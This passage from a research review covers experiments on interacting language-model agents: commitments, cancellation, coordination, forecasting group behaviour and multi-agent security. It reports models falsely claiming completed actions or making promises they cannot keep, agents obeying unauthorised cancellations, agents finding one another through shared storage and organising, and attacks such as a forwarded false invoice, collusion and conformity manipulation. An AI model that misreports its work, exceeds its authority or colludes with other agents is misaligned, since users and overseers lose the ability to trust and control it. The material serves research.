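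Some mixed-model groups had very unequal results. In the restaurant, a lone Llama agent announcing first among four GPT agents averaged $0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 to their $2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap dish when the others announce that they will. GPT and Claude seem to treat announcements as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs.

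This explanation fits only some of the results. Diners at the same table pay the same share, so their payoffs differ only because of how often each orders the expensive dish. The payoffs imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered it practically every time, whereas the lone Llama agent ordered it about 69% of the time among GPT agents and 48% among Claude agents. But the Llama agent was not always the one that went along with announcements, since the Claude agents' orders matched its announcements 80% of the time, while its orders matched their announcements only 55% of the time.

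The gap also reversed when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents. The Llama agents earned $4.38 and the GPT agents $1.53, which implies that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about nine times in ten. This would not happen if Llama were simply trusting and GPT exploitative. The evidence better supports Shi and colleagues' advice that developers test the particular mix of models they plan to deploy.

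### Promises that an agent cannot keep

The agents in these games could always do what they announced. But many chatbots run only when a user writes to them, so one that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" will not send the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out.

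In one experiment, four fairly small open models received 293 requests for things like reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies, the model promised something impossible, and in 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done what the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. It avoided failure mostly by declining or explaining how users could get what they wanted themselves.

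These figures are approximate. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, and human checks showed that the automatic checker flagged too many failures. Tang and colleagues estimate that the small models' failure rate was at least 31.5% after correcting for this overcounting. The rate also depends on the requests, about half of which came from handwritten templates. On real commands to voice assistants, it was 26.2%.

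A scheduling tool reduced failures to 14.8%, but the models still sometimes promised a reminder and never set it. Giving the models information about when they would run reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% if they had no tools, but made no difference if they had a scheduler. Having the model rewrite any reply that the checker flagged worked better, but the rewrite only removed the false promise and did not set the reminder.

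These promises were made to users, but agents can mislead one another in the same way. Suppose a van's agent tells another agent, "I'll let you know when the bridge reopens", and then stops running until it receives a message. An intention has to persist, but no program is running to carry this one out, so the other agent may wait all day.

### Who may cancel a promise

An agent also has to know when a promise is no longer binding. In Singh's account, the creditor or anyone authorised by the rules of the setting can cancel a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow this rule.

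In a typical episode, Alice asks an agent in an office chat to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. Later someone cancels the request. This may be Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the decision, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After some unrelated chatter, a message announces that the agenda is final, and the agent either books the room or doesn't.

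An agent can go wrong by carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation, or by dropping it on the word of someone with no right to cancel. These are the results when the agent had no instructions about who may cancel:

| Model | Carried out the promise after a valid cancellation | Dropped it after an invalid one without asking Alice | Dropped it though nobody cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 18% | 8% |
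| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 64% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 28% | 17% |

The last column helps to distinguish obeying a cancellation from forgetting the promise. Llama dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was probably forgetting them. By contrast, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an unauthorised colleague cancelled it directly. Sol's overall figure is lower because it usually checked with Alice if the colleague had only hinted at cancelling or if the message came from a bot.

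If Alice cancelled a promise and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, five of the six models also did so in at least 67% of runs, while Sol did so in 8%. At the depot, a rival firm's agent could disrupt a delivery without breaking into anything, by telling a van's agent that the delivery was cancelled.

Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph explaining who may cancel. This largely stopped the two stronger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Sol, from obeying people who weren't allowed to cancel. It did little for the smaller models that carried out cancelled promises. GPT-6 Luna did this more often with the paragraph (49% of runs) than without it (21%).

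Five of the models were also asked to keep a ledger of their promises and any changes to them, much like a BDI program's intention store. With the ledger, Gemma carried out 4% of cancelled promises, down from 53%. But without the rule about who may cancel, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs, and most of the models then dropped more promises they should have kept. With both the ledger and the rule, Luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the rule alone. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance.

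The ledger has to record whether a promise is still open. When the experimenters gave Gemma a list showing only what it had promised and to whom, Gemma carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs instead of 53%. The list still showed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it.

### Commitments that software carries out

A model can fail to follow its own ledger. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead turns an agreement between two agents into a plan that software executes. The agents work together in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. In one task, the first agent sees an order for a crafting table, but only the second has the information about which of them must make it.

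Each agent sends a short coded message listing the steps it will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the plans fit together, they become a commitment. The sender must then supply the materials, and the partner must do the rest of the work once the software confirms that the materials arrived.

The coded messages made coordination faster but barely more successful, because agents that used ordinary language already succeeded almost every time. With a small model trained for the job, agents completed all 128 tasks using either method, but the coded messages cut the median time to reach a commitment from 7.1 seconds to 2.3. With a DeepSeek model, agents succeeded in all 768 trials using coded messages and in 766 using ordinary dialogue. Much of the time was saved because the coded messages were short. When the small model put the same information into a wordier structured format,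 it took about as long as with ordinary language.

Agents did better when they committed to several steps at once. On unfamiliar kinds of task, they succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that decided again partway through. This supports Bratman's view that it is useful to decide in advance. However, the Minecraft worlds did not change during a task, so the agents never failed because they stuck to an outdated plan.

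Agents can also keep their commitments and still fail at the task. In one test, the experimenters gave an agent the wrong response about which of the two agents should do the crafting. Over 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled all of them, but they never completed the task as assigned. Because software carried out the agreed steps, the result is weak evidence of whether the models would have kept their commitments if they had been able to abandon them.

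### Coordination without a joint intention

Agents can coordinate without making any promises, or even knowing that other agents exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic problems. Two of the four needed each other's results. In one run, one had to add the digits of 861298 and the other the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number.

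All four agents could save notes in a shared store, but the instructions described it as attached to each agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. In this run, which used GPT-6 Astra, two agents checked the store and found it empty. One then saved its sum, 34, and the other saved 39, each under the name the task used for it. When they checked again, each found the number it was missing, and both submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

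A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description without seeing the original software or results. The table shows the number of runs in which any agent read another's note, and the number in which the two agents that needed each other both got the right answer.

| Model | Read another's note: original | Read another's note: rebuilt | Both correct: original | Both correct: rebuilt |
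|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few valid runs | 34 of 50 | too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
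| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The two versions agree well, except on GPT-5.4 mini. In the rebuilt version, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini often put several actions into one reply. The software rejected these replies, which ruined 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 runs.

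The models differed mainly in whether their agents saved their own results. In the original version, the Gemini 3.7 Flash agents that depended on each other never saved theirs. But when the experimenters put the missing numbers into the store beforehand, these agents found and used them in all 100 runs across both versions.

Coordination also required an agent to look in the store again after its partner had saved something. The instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", which a designer might add just to make agents more careful. GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in 50 of 50 runs with this clause and in 1 of 50 without it. Both versions of the experiment produced these same counts.

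The pairs could solve a problem that neither agent could solve alone, which is an emergent capability in Hammond and colleagues' sense. But there is no evidence of a joint intention. A joint persistent goal, for example, requires mutual belief that both agents want the job done, and nothing had informed these agents that they had partners. In the original version's reasoning logs, only 21 of the 381 agents that needed a partner's result and read another agent's note mentioned another worker or process, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. They seem to have treated the missing number as a value to look up.

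No pair solved the problem when the experimenters secretly gave each agent a separate store, so the pairs needed the shared one. The GPT-6 Astra agents still saved their results in every run. They may have been keeping notes for themselves, but they would probably also have saved their results if they hoped others would read them, because they could not tell the separate stores from the shared one. Abrahamsson and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether agents ever write for others would require varying what the agents know about who can read their notes.

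Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, which biologists first described in termites. The tasks here made this coordination easier because each one named the missing number, so the agent knew what to look for. With different wording and some different settings, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's notes in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents got the right answer in only 13. In a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents also found one another through shared storage, but they then exchanged messages and organised.

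### What stated reasoning can reveal

Some of this evidence depends on what models write about their own plans and reasons, but a written plan might only accompany an action, not cause it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research suggesting that agents' plans can be plausible after-the-fact justifications.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) provides direct evidence that written reasoning can control what small models do. In one test, a Qwen agent had to decide whether to move a log file that might be locked. Using its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 cases where the file was locked and 37 where it was unlocked. When the experimenters swapped in the reasoning the agent had written for the opposite situation, it moved the file in 39 locked cases and 4 unlocked ones. The agent was following the written reasoning even when that reasoning was wrong about the file.

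*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents usually carried out their stated decisions, but that these decisions often did not follow from the agents' reasoning. The measured gap between statement and action differed about tenfold depending on whether the decision was identified by a crude search of the agent's text or by an explicit label. Shi and colleagues largely avoided this measurement problem by asking agents to state their intended action separately from their reasoning.

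Swapping the text would also be a good way to test whether the private plans in the restaurant game affect what agents order. Suppose an agent plans to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. Just before it orders, the experimenter could replace this plan with one to order the cheap dish. If the agent then ordered the cheap dish, the written plan would have affected its choice. If it still ordered the expensive one, something else must have determined its choice.

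Even this would not test whether an intention persists, because each round of the game ends quickly. The office chat is a better test because it includes a delay, distractions and sometimes a good reason to stop. In the chat, Qwen3.5-9B often acknowledged a cancellation and then booked the room anyway. Keeping a ledger reduced the share of cancelled promises it carried out from 67% to 6%. A ledger would be unlikely to help so much if the agent had secretly intended to book the room all along, so it had probably lost track of the cancellation rather than been deceitful.

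## Experiments on predicting a population from its members

Tests on single agents and small groups are much more useful if their results predict how a large population will behave. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that collective behaviour "cannot be reliably inferred solely from the individual agents" and that researchers should study whole societies of agents instead. They present no experiments of their own, but cite earlier ones in which groups of agents developed strong shared biases although the individual agents had none.

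Other researchers have predicted the behaviour of groups of agents from measurements of single ones, sometimes very accurately. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as measuring an individual. A researcher could ask a delivery agent which route it prefers when no other van is on the road, but the answer would reveal little about a fleet. Asking what the agent would do after seeing one van take the ring road, then two, and so on up to nineteen, would give its response function. A forecast built on response functions needs a theory of how the agents react to one another, but not of what they intend.

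### Measuring one agent

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this approach on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent's prompt described it as a social media user trying to maximise engagement, and included a political post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to whether it would share the post too. Two of the four posts opposed migration, one supported defunding the police and one supported the right to own a gun.

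At the start, a few randomly chosen agents (the seeds) share the post. In each round, an agent makes a decision only if more of its contacts have shared since it last decided. An agent that declines may decide again later, but sharing is permanent. Agents have no memory, so their decisions don't take earlier refusals into account. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

The response function here, *f*(*m*, *k*), is the probability that an agent shares a post in a single decision when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each pair of *m* and *k*, covering 147 values of *k* up to 155 and every possible *m* for each. This took about two million queries per post. With 200 answers, the standard error of each estimated probability is at most 3.5 percentage points.

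Granovetter and later theorists had to assume that people react either to the number of others taking part or to the proportion. These agents did neither. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, it shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows the point at which an agent became more likely than not to share:

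| Number of contacts | Proportion that must have shared | The same threshold as a number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% | About 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | About 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | About 12 to 18 |

Agents with more contacts needed a larger number (last column) but a smaller proportion (middle column), so they weren't reacting to the number alone or the proportion alone. One fifth is therefore far too few for an agent with 10 contacts, but it is close to the threshold or above it for an agent with 100.

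Repeated chances make the difference larger. By the time 20 contacts have shared, an agent has had 20 opportunities to join them, while an agent with two sharing contacts has had two. Even if every decision had the same 5% chance of a yes, the agent with two chances would share 10% of the time and the agent with 20 chances 64% of the time. In general, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have done so is:

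*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

This is mathematically the same as giving each agent a fixed, hidden threshold at random, with *F*(*m*, *k*) as the chance that the threshold is *m* or lower. The agents can therefore be treated as a version of Granovetter's crowd in which an experimenter has measured the thresholds.

### A cascade worked by hand

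A small example with invented numbers shows how to predict a cascade from these probabilities and what goes wrong if a forecaster averages them.

Suppose the depot's dispatching agent has four contacts, the agents of vans A, B, C and D. A and B are also in contact with each other, and so are C and D. The dispatching agent passes on a tip about a cheap charging point, and each van's agent decides whether to pass it on too. These are the probabilities of a yes in a single decision:

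| Contacts that have passed it on | Van's agent (2 contacts) | Dispatching agent (4 contacts) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the first round, A and B each see that one of their two contacts has passed on the tip. There is an 81% chance that both decline, in which case the tip gets no further on their side. There is a 1% chance that both pass it on, and an 18% chance that exactly one does. If exactly one does, the other agent then sees that both its contacts have passed on the tip, and has a 90% chance of doing the same. Altogether, there is a 17.2% chance that A and B both pass on the tip and a 1.8% chance that only one does.

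The same is true of C and D. So on average, 0.7 of the four vans' agents pass on the tip, and all four do so only 3% of the time.

A forecaster could also measure both kinds of agent but keep only the average for each proportion. The chance of a yes at one half would then be 50%, and the same calculation would give a 70% chance that A and B both pass on the tip. The forecaster would expect 2.9 of the four agents to pass it on, and all four to do so 49% of the time.

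The forecast is wrong because half of the average comes from the dispatching agent, which had already passed on the tip and had no further decisions to make. Giving each of the five agents equal weight would lower the average at one half to 26%, but the forecaster would still expect 1.7 agents to pass on the tip instead of 0.7.

### Predicting the tipping point

1,000 agents have too many possible outcomes to list, but a computer can simulate the cascade many times, drawing each decision at random from the measured probabilities instead of querying the model. A mean-field theory can also predict the cascade's final size without simulation. It replaces the actual contacts with a single probability *q* that a contact ends up sharing.

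The theory is easiest to follow with another invented rule. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have shared. Let *s* be the proportion of seeds. A contact is either a seed or an agent that shares because at least two of its own three other contacts do. The probability that at least two of three share is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, so:

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

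The cascade grows until *q* reaches the smallest value that satisfies this equation. The tipping point is reached when exactly one ninth of the agents are seeds. If 11% are seeds, *q* stops at about 0.22, and the cascade reaches about 30% of the population. If 12% are seeds, the only solution is *q* = 1, so everyone shares.

Baumann and Starnini replaced the invented rule with the measured *F* and averaged the equation over the numbers of contacts in each network. They then compared its predictions with full simulations of the cascade, in which every agent queried the model. They defined the tipping point as the proportion of seeds at which the cascade reached half the population. In a random network with an average of five contacts, the tipping points for the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% in the simulations, and the theory predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. In a network with a few very well-connected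 agents, or hubs, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, and the theory predicted 4.4% to 13.3%.

A forecast did much worse when it used a response averaged over numbers of contacts, with each number counted once. In the network with hubs, it predicted that every post would tip with at most 1% of the agents as seeds. Most agents in this network have three to five contacts. Only 11% have ten or more, but their numbers of contacts vary so widely that they make up 94% of the average. The forecast therefore treats ordinary agents almost as if they were hubs, which share when a much smaller proportion of their contacts has done so.

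The averaged response put the final size of the cascade off by an average of 14 percentage points across the four posts and three networks. Weighting the average by how many agents had each number of contacts reduced the error to 9 points, and weighting it by how often a contact had that number reduced it to about 8. A response measured only for agents with 155 contacts was usually even less accurate. When Baumann and Starnini applied it by proportion, every network tipped with 0.5% of agents as seeds, but the post hardly spread when they applied it by number.

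A forecaster cannot correct the averaged prediction by a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction. Averaging usually made cascades look easier to start than they were, but it did the opposite for the post about guns in a sparse network, where agents had two contacts on average. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared this post, shared it 82% of the time. The averaged response was only 45%, so the prediction missed a cascade that spread from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%. The size of the error is also hard to guess. In the random network with five contacts on average, the responses to three posts depended on the number of contacts to almost the same degree, yet the averaging errors were 4, 7 and 11 points. An error in the response affects the prediction only at the combinations of *m* and *k* that the cascade passes through, and it has the largest effect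 near a tipping point.

Predictions from the fully measured response also had errors. The post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted, and in the two networks without hubs, the true cascades were closer to the averaged forecast than to the fully measured one. This is surprising because the measurement covered all the information the agents had.

For the same reason, the success of the other predictions is less surprising than it looks. An agent that sees only a post and two numbers has nothing else to respond to, and Baumann and Starnini say that they expected the agreement. They have shown that a population of very simple agents is predictable, and that predicting even this population takes a detailed measurement. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the largest number of contacts, so doubling that maximum would take about four times as many.

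### Following a majority

Forecasting is cheaper when every agent sees the whole group. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent a list of the opinions held by all the others and asked which of two meaningless options it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree. For nine of the ten models, one formula described the responses well:

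*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*βm*)]

*P* is the probability that an agent supports the first option, and *m* is the proportion of the group that supports that option minus the proportion that supports the other. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to go against small majorities.

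Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1, an agent that reconsiders chooses the first option about 60% of the time, and the majority doesn't grow. If *β* is 2, the agent chooses it 69% of the time, and the majority grows until about 98% of the group agrees. In a group of 50, about one agent still dissents, and chance soon produces unanimity. In a group of 500, about ten dissent, and they would all have to change their minds at nearly the same time. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group can become unanimous in a reasonable time only if *β* is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

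They also found that *β* usually fell as the group grew. Together, these effects limited unanimity to groups of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required level at 1,000, the largest size they tried. When they let groups run, the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree closely followed the theory, while the times for Llama and GPT-4o rose steeply near their predicted limits. However, they ran each size at most five times, and the group of 1,000 only once.

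Newer models do not seem to follow the same trend. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The S-shaped formula still fitted, but the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew. The models' bias towards one option tended to weaken. The S shape may therefore be fairly general, but a forecaster has to measure the majority force again for each model and cannot assume that it falls with group size.

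### Agreeing on a word

The biased groups that Lee and colleagues cite come from the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each chooses one of two words. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used this game to study how group size affects outcomes. An agent gained 100 points if its word matched its partner's and lost 50 if it did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and was told to maximise its own score.

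A group's choice often differed from what its members preferred at the start. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly identical initial tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups running on two of them settled on "her", while groups running on the other two settled on "his".

These results support Lee and colleagues if measuring an agent means asking for its first choice. But Flint and colleagues also measured each model's choice probabilities in all 1,365 possible states of a five-meeting memory. Simulations using these stored probabilities closely matched groups in which every agent queried the model. The group's bias was therefore already present in the members' responses, though not in their first choices. For example, suppose an agent chooses "left" and "right" equally often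 at first but picks "left" 60% of the time after a mismatch. A group of such agents would drift towards "left", even though a test of their first choices would show no bias.

Larger groups were easier to predict. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. In small groups, a few early chance matches can decide the result, while in large ones chance mostly averages out. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

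For very large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field theory that tracks the proportion of agents in each memory state. If *x*ₖ is the proportion in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*, then:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving state *k*, and the sums count agents arriving in it. A convention is stable if, under the equation, the group returns to it after a small disturbance. This explained why large groups nearly always chose the same word, and why large Llama groups never agreed on "less" or "more", because neither convention was stable.

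The mean-field equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same stored responses in networks of up to 100,000 agents that met only their contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every kind of network. In the other two, the network changed the winner. With 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every time if all the agents could meet, but "he" won every time if each had only four contacts. Agreement also took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks. In one case, a population that could not agree when everyone mixed did agree when agents kept the same contacts. This depended on repeated meetings making neighbours' memories similar, which the equation ignores.

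Passaro and colleagues could use the same responses in every network because an agent in the naming game sees only its own past meetings, not how many contacts it has. Baumann and Starnini's prompts included that number, so changing the network changed the agents' decisions as well as whom they could influence.

### Groups that exchange arguments

Real agents usually send more than a single word or a yes. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran over 10,000 groups in which agents wrote short messages giving an opinion and one reason for it. Most groups had 32 agents and ran for eight rounds. The agents answered either mathematics problems with two possible answers or agree-or-disagree political questions. Each agent had its own expertise or personal profile and received messages in two inboxes, one for friendly contacts and one for unfriendly ones.

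Their model predicts each agent's next opinion from three things: the balance of opinion among its friendly contacts, the balance among its unfriendly contacts, and its own leaning. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of friendly and unfriendly contacts in favour minus the numbers against, and *g* is the agent's leaning, the probability that it will be in favour is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*aA* + *bB* + *g*))

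The weights *a* and *b* show how strongly each kind of contact pulls the agent towards its own opinion. El and colleagues estimated them from changes of opinion inside groups, not from tests on agents one at a time. Their results therefore show that compact rules can predict a group, but not that tests on isolated agents would have been enough to find those rules.

They scored the predictions on new questions, giving equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that did not. On this scale, always predicting no change from one round to the next scores 50%. The model scored 75% to 86% when predicting one round ahead. It scored lower, 61% to 77%, when predicting the whole run from only the opening opinions, because errors in one round carry over to the next.

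Knowing who was in contact with whom helped some forecasts much more than others. For GPT-4o mini on political questions, the forecasting model that used these contacts scored 77% over whole runs, compared with 57% for a mean-field version that used only the group's average opinion. For a small Gemma model on mathematics, both versions scored about 68%.

The model was better at predicting the share of groups that would end up in each of five patterns, such as a lasting split or a reversal of the majority. Its predictions were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics, and by about 10 at most. The model overestimated how often individual agents went back and forth, but these errors mostly cancelled out in the totals.

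Some of what it missed may be impossible to predict. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and contacts, and the runs often ended in different patterns because of randomness in the models' answers. When the runs differed, no forecast based on the starting conditions could get all four right, though it could still give the correct probability of each pattern.

### How far the predictions reach

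The evidence is strongest for agents that choose between two options and have little or no memory. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that De Marzo and colleagues' agents also had no correct answer to find and no reward, and that none had more information than the others. Baumann and Starnini used one small model and one prompt, and did not check whether rewording the posts would change the results.

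Memory gives a forecaster more responses to measure and can invalidate the formula for repeated chances. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing each time it decides. After ten independent decisions, there is a 65% chance that it has shared. But if it remembers its first refusal and keeps refusing, the chance stays at 10%. A forecaster can measure the response to every possible history, as Flint and colleagues did, but the number of histories grows quickly with the length of memory. Extending the memory in the naming game from five meetings to ten would raise the number from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. An agent that keeps written notes would have too many possible histories to measure, so the forecaster would have to find a few features of the history that matter.

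Mixing models seems less of a problem. El and colleagues tested groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their model scored 80% to 82% one round ahead and 67% to 70% over whole runs, about as well as in groups with a single model. However, they fitted it to mixed groups, so it is still possible that agents respond differently to different partners, in which case measuring each model separately would not be enough. In the restaurant game, for example, a lone Llama agent ordered the expensive dish more often among GPT agents than among Claude agents. It could have been reacting to what the others announced and ordered, which a detailed enough response function would capture.

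Prediction is also possible when agents exchange free-form messages, since El and colleagues' model worked fairly well even though it ignored everything in a message except which side it took. But the rest of the content did seem to matter. On mathematics problems, friendly contacts with the correct answer had more influence than those with the wrong one, perhaps because they gave better reasons. A new and persuasive argument could therefore move a group in a way that counting opinions would not predict. Flint and colleagues also tried a version of the naming game in which agents gave brief reasons for their choices. Larger groups were again more predictable, but the extra cost limited group size.

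Deployed agents can differ from all of these in more basic ways. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that have lasting memory, share a collection of tools, and can act without a prompt or decline to respond to one. A response function requires the researcher to know what the agent will respond to and which actions it can take. An agent that writes and shares a new tool adds an action the researcher had not listed.

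Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that no measurement of individual agents can predict a group, but they may be right about the societies they have in mind. Members of such a society have their own objectives, share rules, make decisions independently, and form a large population that interacts over time. Lee and colleagues think no existing system fully meets all four conditions, so their claim is hard to test at present, and the successful predictions are about simpler systems.

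Baumann and Starnini suggest narrowing the gap by starting with the simple response function, then adding personas, memory and other features one at a time until the predicted and simulated populations agree. Any remaining difference would measure how unpredictable that agent design was. At the depot, this might mean measuring how an agent reacts to the number of vans on the ring road, then checking whether its reaction also depends on yesterday's delays or on which firm owns the vans.

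Strategic agents are also harder to predict because they can react to the forecast itself. None of these experiments tested agents that could gain by proving a forecaster wrong. The naming game comes closest to a strategic setting, but both players want to match. Suppose all twenty vans would take the ring road, and the dispatcher predicts this and publishes the prediction. Agents that want to avoid the jam will switch to the back streets, making the prediction wrong even if every measurement behind it was accurate. A forecast of the stable split, with fifteen vans on the ring road and five on the back streets, could remain correct after it was published.

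## Experiments on the security of interacting agents

Suppose one agent at the depot reads email from customers and another pays invoices. A tester sends a false invoice first to the mail agent, which cannot make payments, and then to the payment agent, which refuses it because it takes requests only from colleagues. Both agents pass these separate tests. When they work together, however, the mail agent forwards the invoice, as its job requires, and the payment agent pays it because the request came from a colleague.

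Agents that are secure separately can form an insecure system. The payment agent is safe only if the other agents never pass on false requests, and neither test checked this. Testing each agent more thoroughly on its own would not reveal the problem, because neither agent breaks its own rules.

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on how individually safe agents fail together. It traces each attack from its entry point, through the interactions that carry it, to the failure it causes. An attack can enter through outside content, an ordinary user, a member of the group, or shared infrastructure such as a message router. It can then travel through messages, shared memory, delegated authority or a group decision. Failures include corrupted group decisions, leaks, loss of service and unauthorised actions. The false invoice, for example, enters as outside content, travels through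 a message and the payment agent's authority, and ends in an unauthorised payment.

Yang and colleagues call a failure in a group inherited if it would happen just as easily to a single agent. Interaction can also amplify a failure, for example by spreading it further, or create one that no agent would produce alone, as with the invoice. Other failures, such as collusion or a rigged vote, can only be defined for a group. Experimenters can often separate these cases by running the attack again without the interaction. Of the 44 security evaluations in the survey, 21 tested failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of these included a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack worked on a group, but not that interaction made the failure worse.

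### Conformity

Hostile members can change a group's decision just by adding to the apparent majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* describes experiments on nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. As in the earlier experiments on following a majority, agents saw everyone else's opinion before choosing and had no memory. In this study, a group's natural preference is the opinion it reaches from an even split, and the group is misaligned if it settles on the opposite one, regardless of which opinion is right.

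Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split consistently came to prefer "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". When 70% of the agents started out favouring biological sex classification, some groups still came to prefer self-identification and others didn't. When 90% did, almost every group continued to favour biological sex classification. But groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewable energy, whatever their starting point.

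The S-shaped formula for following a majority explains the difference once it includes a bias:

*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

The new term, *h*, is the agent's bias towards the first opinion. As before, *m* is that opinion's lead over the other and *β* is the majority force.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent that sees an evenly divided group then chooses its preferred opinion 60% of the time. A large group will drift towards that opinion as long as no more than about 60% of its members hold the other one. Above that level, it drifts the opposite way and settles with about 97% of the agents holding the opinion they are biased against. A group can get stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and the bias is small enough:

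|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*

When *β* is 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In further runs that started with 95% of agents on the wrong side, the formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed there from those that recovered.

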